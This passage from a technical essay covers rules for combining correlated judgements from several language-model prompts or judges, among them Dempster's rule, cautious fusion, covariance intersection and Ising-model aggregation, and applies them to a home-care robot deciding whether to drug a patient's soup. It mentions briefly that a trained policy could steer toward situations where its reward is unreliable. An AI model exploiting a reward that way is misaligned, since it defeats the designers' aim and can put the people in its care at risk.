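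Kennes (1991), in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective*, described an earlier version of the rule as the most cautious way to accept both reports. The rule assumes only that both reports are reliable, not that they come from distinct sources.

It can also separate shared evidence from the rest. Suppose Ann and Ben read the same newspaper story, which leaves 0.4 on "don't know". Each has also spoken to a different bystander, whose account alone would leave 0.5 for Ann and 0.7 for Ben. Ann's report then leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and Ben's leaves 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The rules give these beliefs in a red light:

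| Calculation | Left on "don't know" | Belief in red |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, newspaper counted twice | 0.056 | 94% |
| Correct, newspaper counted once | 0.14 | 86% |
| Cautious rule | 0.20 | 80% |

The cautious rule counts the newspaper once, but it also discards the account from Ben's bystander, because taking the minimum keeps only the stronger of the two private accounts.

#### Making room for "don't know"

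You can't apply the rule directly to AMULED's reports. If a report puts its mass on single actions and leaves $m(\Omega)$ on "don't know", the value for each action is

$$w(a) = \frac{m(\Omega)}{m(a) + m(\Omega)}.$$

AMULED assigns no probability to "don't know", so $w(a)$ is 0 for every action with nonzero probability. An action at 1% and an action at 99% both get 0, so taking the minimum doesn't distinguish them, and the final rescaling divides zero by zero.

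Discounting, which Haenni used for the two doctors, solves this by moving a little of each prompt's mass to "don't know". Denœux argues that nearly every state of belief should have some mass there anyway. Even for a coin toss, putting 50% on heads and 50% on tails assumes a perfectly balanced coin, and no real coin is perfectly balanced.

If every prompt gets the same discount, the cautious rule gives each action a combined mass proportional to the highest probability any prompt gave it. The formula above implies that $1/w(a) - 1$ equals $m(a)/m(\Omega)$, which is proportional to the probability the prompt gave the action, so the smallest $w(a)$ comes from the prompt that gave the action the highest probability.

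This rule gives a sensible result for the home-care robot's dilemma. With a 1% discount, drugging the soup and respecting the refusal get just under 50% each, and locking the door gets about 0.5%. But one eccentric prompt is enough to promote a bad action, however many other prompts count against it.

*A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2018) describes methods for deciding how much to discount a source. Some estimate its reliability from its record on known cases, and others use how much it conflicts with the other sources. Discounting theory prompts by conflict would favour correlated prompts, as AMULED's credibility weights do.

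The assumption that every source is reliable also fits badly if the theories are rivals, since at most one of them can be true. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) lists a companion rule, the *bold disjunctive rule*, for overlapping sources of which at least one is reliable. It moves belief to wider sets such as "A or B", which avoids overstating the evidence but gives a robot little guidance.

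#### Four prompts against one

In an earlier example, four prompts gave braking 80% and a fifth gave it 20%. The rules disagree widely about what follows:

| Rule | Braking | When this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 98% | all five prompts make unrelated errors |
| Common exponent, $\rho = 0.5$ | 80% | every pair of prompts overlaps equally |
| Logarithmic pool | 70% | as a limit, when the overlap is nearly total |
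| Linear pool | 68% | exactly one theory is true, each with 20% credence |
| Cautious rule, equal discounts | 50% | the four share one guess and the fifth is independent |

None of these assumptions justifies AMULED's 99.7%. The five probabilities alone can't tell you which row to use.

### Rules for partly independent sources

The cautious rule gives separate evidence too little credit, and Dempster's rule gives shared evidence too much. Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane (2015), in *Combining partially independent belief functions*, propose a weighted average of the two results:

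$$m(A) = \gamma\, m_{\text{independent}}(A) + (1-\gamma)\, m_{\text{cautious}}(A).$$

Here $\gamma$ runs from 0 for fully dependent sources to 1 for fully independent ones, and $m_{\text{independent}}$ is Dempster's rule without the final rescaling. If two reports each put 0.6 on red, the independent result is 0.84, the cautious result is 0.6, and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives their average, 0.72. This average is exactly right if there is a 50% chance that Ben is repeating Ann, because it then weighs two situations that could each be real.

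The formula is reasonable, but the way Chebbah and colleagues measure $\gamma$ is much weaker. They sort each source's past reports into groups of similar ones and check whether the two sources put the same cases together. The more the groups match, the more dependent they take the sources to be. But two excellent doctors who have never met would also group patients alike, so this method counts shared accuracy as dependence.

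For more than two sources, they set $\gamma$ to the value for the *most* independent pair. A group of four copies and one outsider would then count as largely independent, so the copies would be double-counted again. They tested the method only on artificial data, where sources with independently generated reports scored 0.68 on average instead of 1.

Cattaneo's rule needs no estimate of $\gamma$. It fills in the table of paired masses so that the contradictory cells are as small as possible. For the newspaper story, this gives the right answer of 0.6. But when Ann says "red" with mass 0.6 and Clara says "green" with mass 0.5, it reduces the conflict from 0.30 to 0.10 only by putting no mass in the cell where both are guessing. Using the rule here therefore means assuming that Ann and Clara never guess at the same time, which is a strong claim about how they depend on each other.

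### When nobody knows the correlation

Robotics engineers often have this problem. When two robots estimate a position and exchange results, it soon becomes unclear how much of each robot's estimate came from the other. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that multiplying the estimates as if they were independent gives a result with too little uncertainty.

*Covariance intersection* avoids this. Given two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe their uncertainty, it chooses a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and computes

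$$\Sigma^{-1} = \omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}, \qquad x = \Sigma\left[\omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1}x_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}x_2\right].$$

The result's stated precision never exceeds its actual precision, whatever the correlation, provided that the same is true of the two original estimates. Koliander and colleagues point out that this rule is the logarithmic pool for normal distributions, with $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ as the exponents.

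*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the loss of precision with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them would halve the variance if they were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

Covariance intersection can do better when the sources are good at different things. Suppose one prompt estimates the harm an action does with a variance of 1, and how seriously it breaks a duty with a variance of 9. A second prompt has these variances reversed. With $\omega = 0.5$, both combined estimates have a variance of 1.8. Independent sources would give 0.9, but 1.8 is still far better than 9, and getting it doesn't require measuring any correlation. This seems a good use of theory prompts, because each one contributes information about what its theory emphasizes, without agreement having to count as confirmation.

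The main complaint about covariance intersection is that it is too pessimistic. The textbook chapter *State Estimation* (2026) says that it treats all the data as totally correlated and can't exploit any independent information. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) instead describes a method that finds the most harmful possible correlation and prepares for it. In one of the paper's examples, covariance intersection gave a very conservative bound on the error.

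### Learning the dependence from the votes

A more ambitious approach is to model how the judges influence or resemble one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this for language models that vote yes or no. It uses the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way.

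Write $y_i = 1$ if judge $i$ votes yes and $y_i = 0$ if it votes no. The log-odds that yes is correct are then

$$c + \sum_i u_i\,y_i + \sum_{i<k} t_{ik}\,y_i\,y_k.$$

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adjusts for pairs of judges. When $t_{ik}$ is negative, a yes from both judges counts for less than their two votes would separately. If the judges resemble one another as strongly when the answer is yes as when it is no, every $t_{ik}$ is 0, and the rule is again a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that allow for the dependence.

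In one example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, but this time judge 1 votes no while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. Treating the votes as independent gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 1 and 3 are about 25 times as likely to split this way when the answer is no. The example is rather artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong, but it shows that assuming independence can produce a large error even when the error rates used for all the judges are right.

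#### More judges don't always help

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a rule based on independence can keep making mistakes however many judges you add, even when each judge is better than chance. In a case like those they describe, with simplified numbers, 70% of the judges vote no when the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, the judges tend to vote together. Nine tenths of them vote yes 80% of the time, and nine tenths vote no the other 20%.

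A single judge is right at least 70% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. With a thousand judges, a majority as large as 900 votes for no occurs only when the answer is yes, but the independent rule treats it as overwhelming evidence for no. If both answers are equally common, the independent rule is still wrong in 10% of cases, while a rule that accounts for the pattern makes almost no mistakes.

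The theorem shows that assuming independence can be harmful, but it doesn't show that modelling dependence always helps. In this example, the shared mistake is detectable because 90% of the judges vote no instead of the usual 70%. If 90% also voted no when no was correct, the two situations would look identical, and no formula could distinguish them.

#### How well it works

The experiments used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. They judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct. These are the accuracies, averaged over 20 trials:

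| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same dependence for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different dependence for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The full model beat the weighted vote by seven or eight percentage points on every task. This is encouraging because Kohli found that weighting judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. But the gains came from six separate models with one prompt per task, and nobody has shown the same improvement for one model applying five ethical theories.

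The method learned its parameters without seeing any correct answers. It alternated between guessing the answers from the current parameters and fitting the parameters to those guesses, using between 1,000 and 3,000 examples per task. This works if the main pattern in the votes is the difference between true and false. For ethical verdicts, the main pattern might be something else, such as whether the model recognises a situation as a moral dilemma. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the result on a small set of labelled cases.

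### What a better formula can't supply

Rules that do more than average the reports need an estimate of how dependent the sources are, and the most reliable estimate usually comes from a set of cases with known answers. In the example with five reports of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), raising the estimated correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of the first answer from 70% to 58%.

The correlation may also change. A designer might measure it on ordinary scenes and then train a policy that steers toward unusual ones, where the prompts fail together more often. The exponent would then be too large in the scenes where the reward is least reliable.

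None of these rules can correct an error that affects every report equally, and neither could the ensembles of reward models. If the model misses the doctor's note about the heart pills under all five prompts and gives the same wrong answer each time, any idempotent rule returns that answer. Comparing such reports with outside answers can show that they are usually too favourable, and you can then correct each report before combining them.

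### Building the reward in order

A designer should first decide whether to treat the theories as rivals, parties to a bargain, or witnesses, because that choice determines what the combined score means. Rivals call for a linear pool weighted by credence, and parties to a bargain call for a bargaining or voting rule. Agreement among the theories should raise the score only if the designer treats them as witnesses.

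The same system can use more than one of these rules. Several models can judge, well or badly, whether deontology forbids drugging the soup with the heart pills, so their answers can be combined as evidence on that question even if the theories are rivals. Agreement between the models then increases confidence about what a theory implies, but not confidence that the theory is true. Suppose three models each put 80% on deontology forbidding it, and their reports have a correlation of 0.39. The dependence-adjusted exponent raises this to 91%. If the same procedure gives a 30% probability that consequentialism forbids it, and you have equal credence in the two theories, the probability that drugging the soup is wrong is the average, about 61%.

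The next step is to measure dependence on cases with answer keys, using a separate key for each theory. The designer can also use these cases to check each source's calibration, which matters because the formulas assume that claims reported at 80% are true 80% of the time. A designer who can't measure dependence should use the linear pool or, for numerical estimates, covariance intersection. Once dependence is measured, the exponent is the simplest way to account for it. AMULED, for example, could replace its power of 5 with the effective number of sources. If the resulting reward is too weak to train on, lowering the penalty for leaving the base policy will increase the reward's influence without misstating the evidence.

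Once the rule is in place, adding different sources usually helps more than adding prompts. Based on rough figures from Ji and Kohli, five models with one prompt each provide about as much evidence as 1.95 independent sources, compared with 1.35 for one model with five prompts. Running all 25 combinations takes five times as many calls and raises the figure to only about 2.2.

A human judgement can add more, if the person examines the case before seeing the model's answer. Suppose five prompts with a correlation of 0.6 each give an 80% probability that an action is right. Together they justify odds of about 7.7 to 1 that it is. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time then objects, and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's, the probability falls to 46%. It would stay above 99% if the five prompts were counted as independent.

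Finally, the system should store the separate verdicts along with the combined number. An average of 50% can come from two verdicts near 50%, or from one strongly for an action and one strongly against it. In the first case, better information about the scene may settle the question. In the second, the theories may really conflict, and the robot has a reason to ask someone before it touches the soup.
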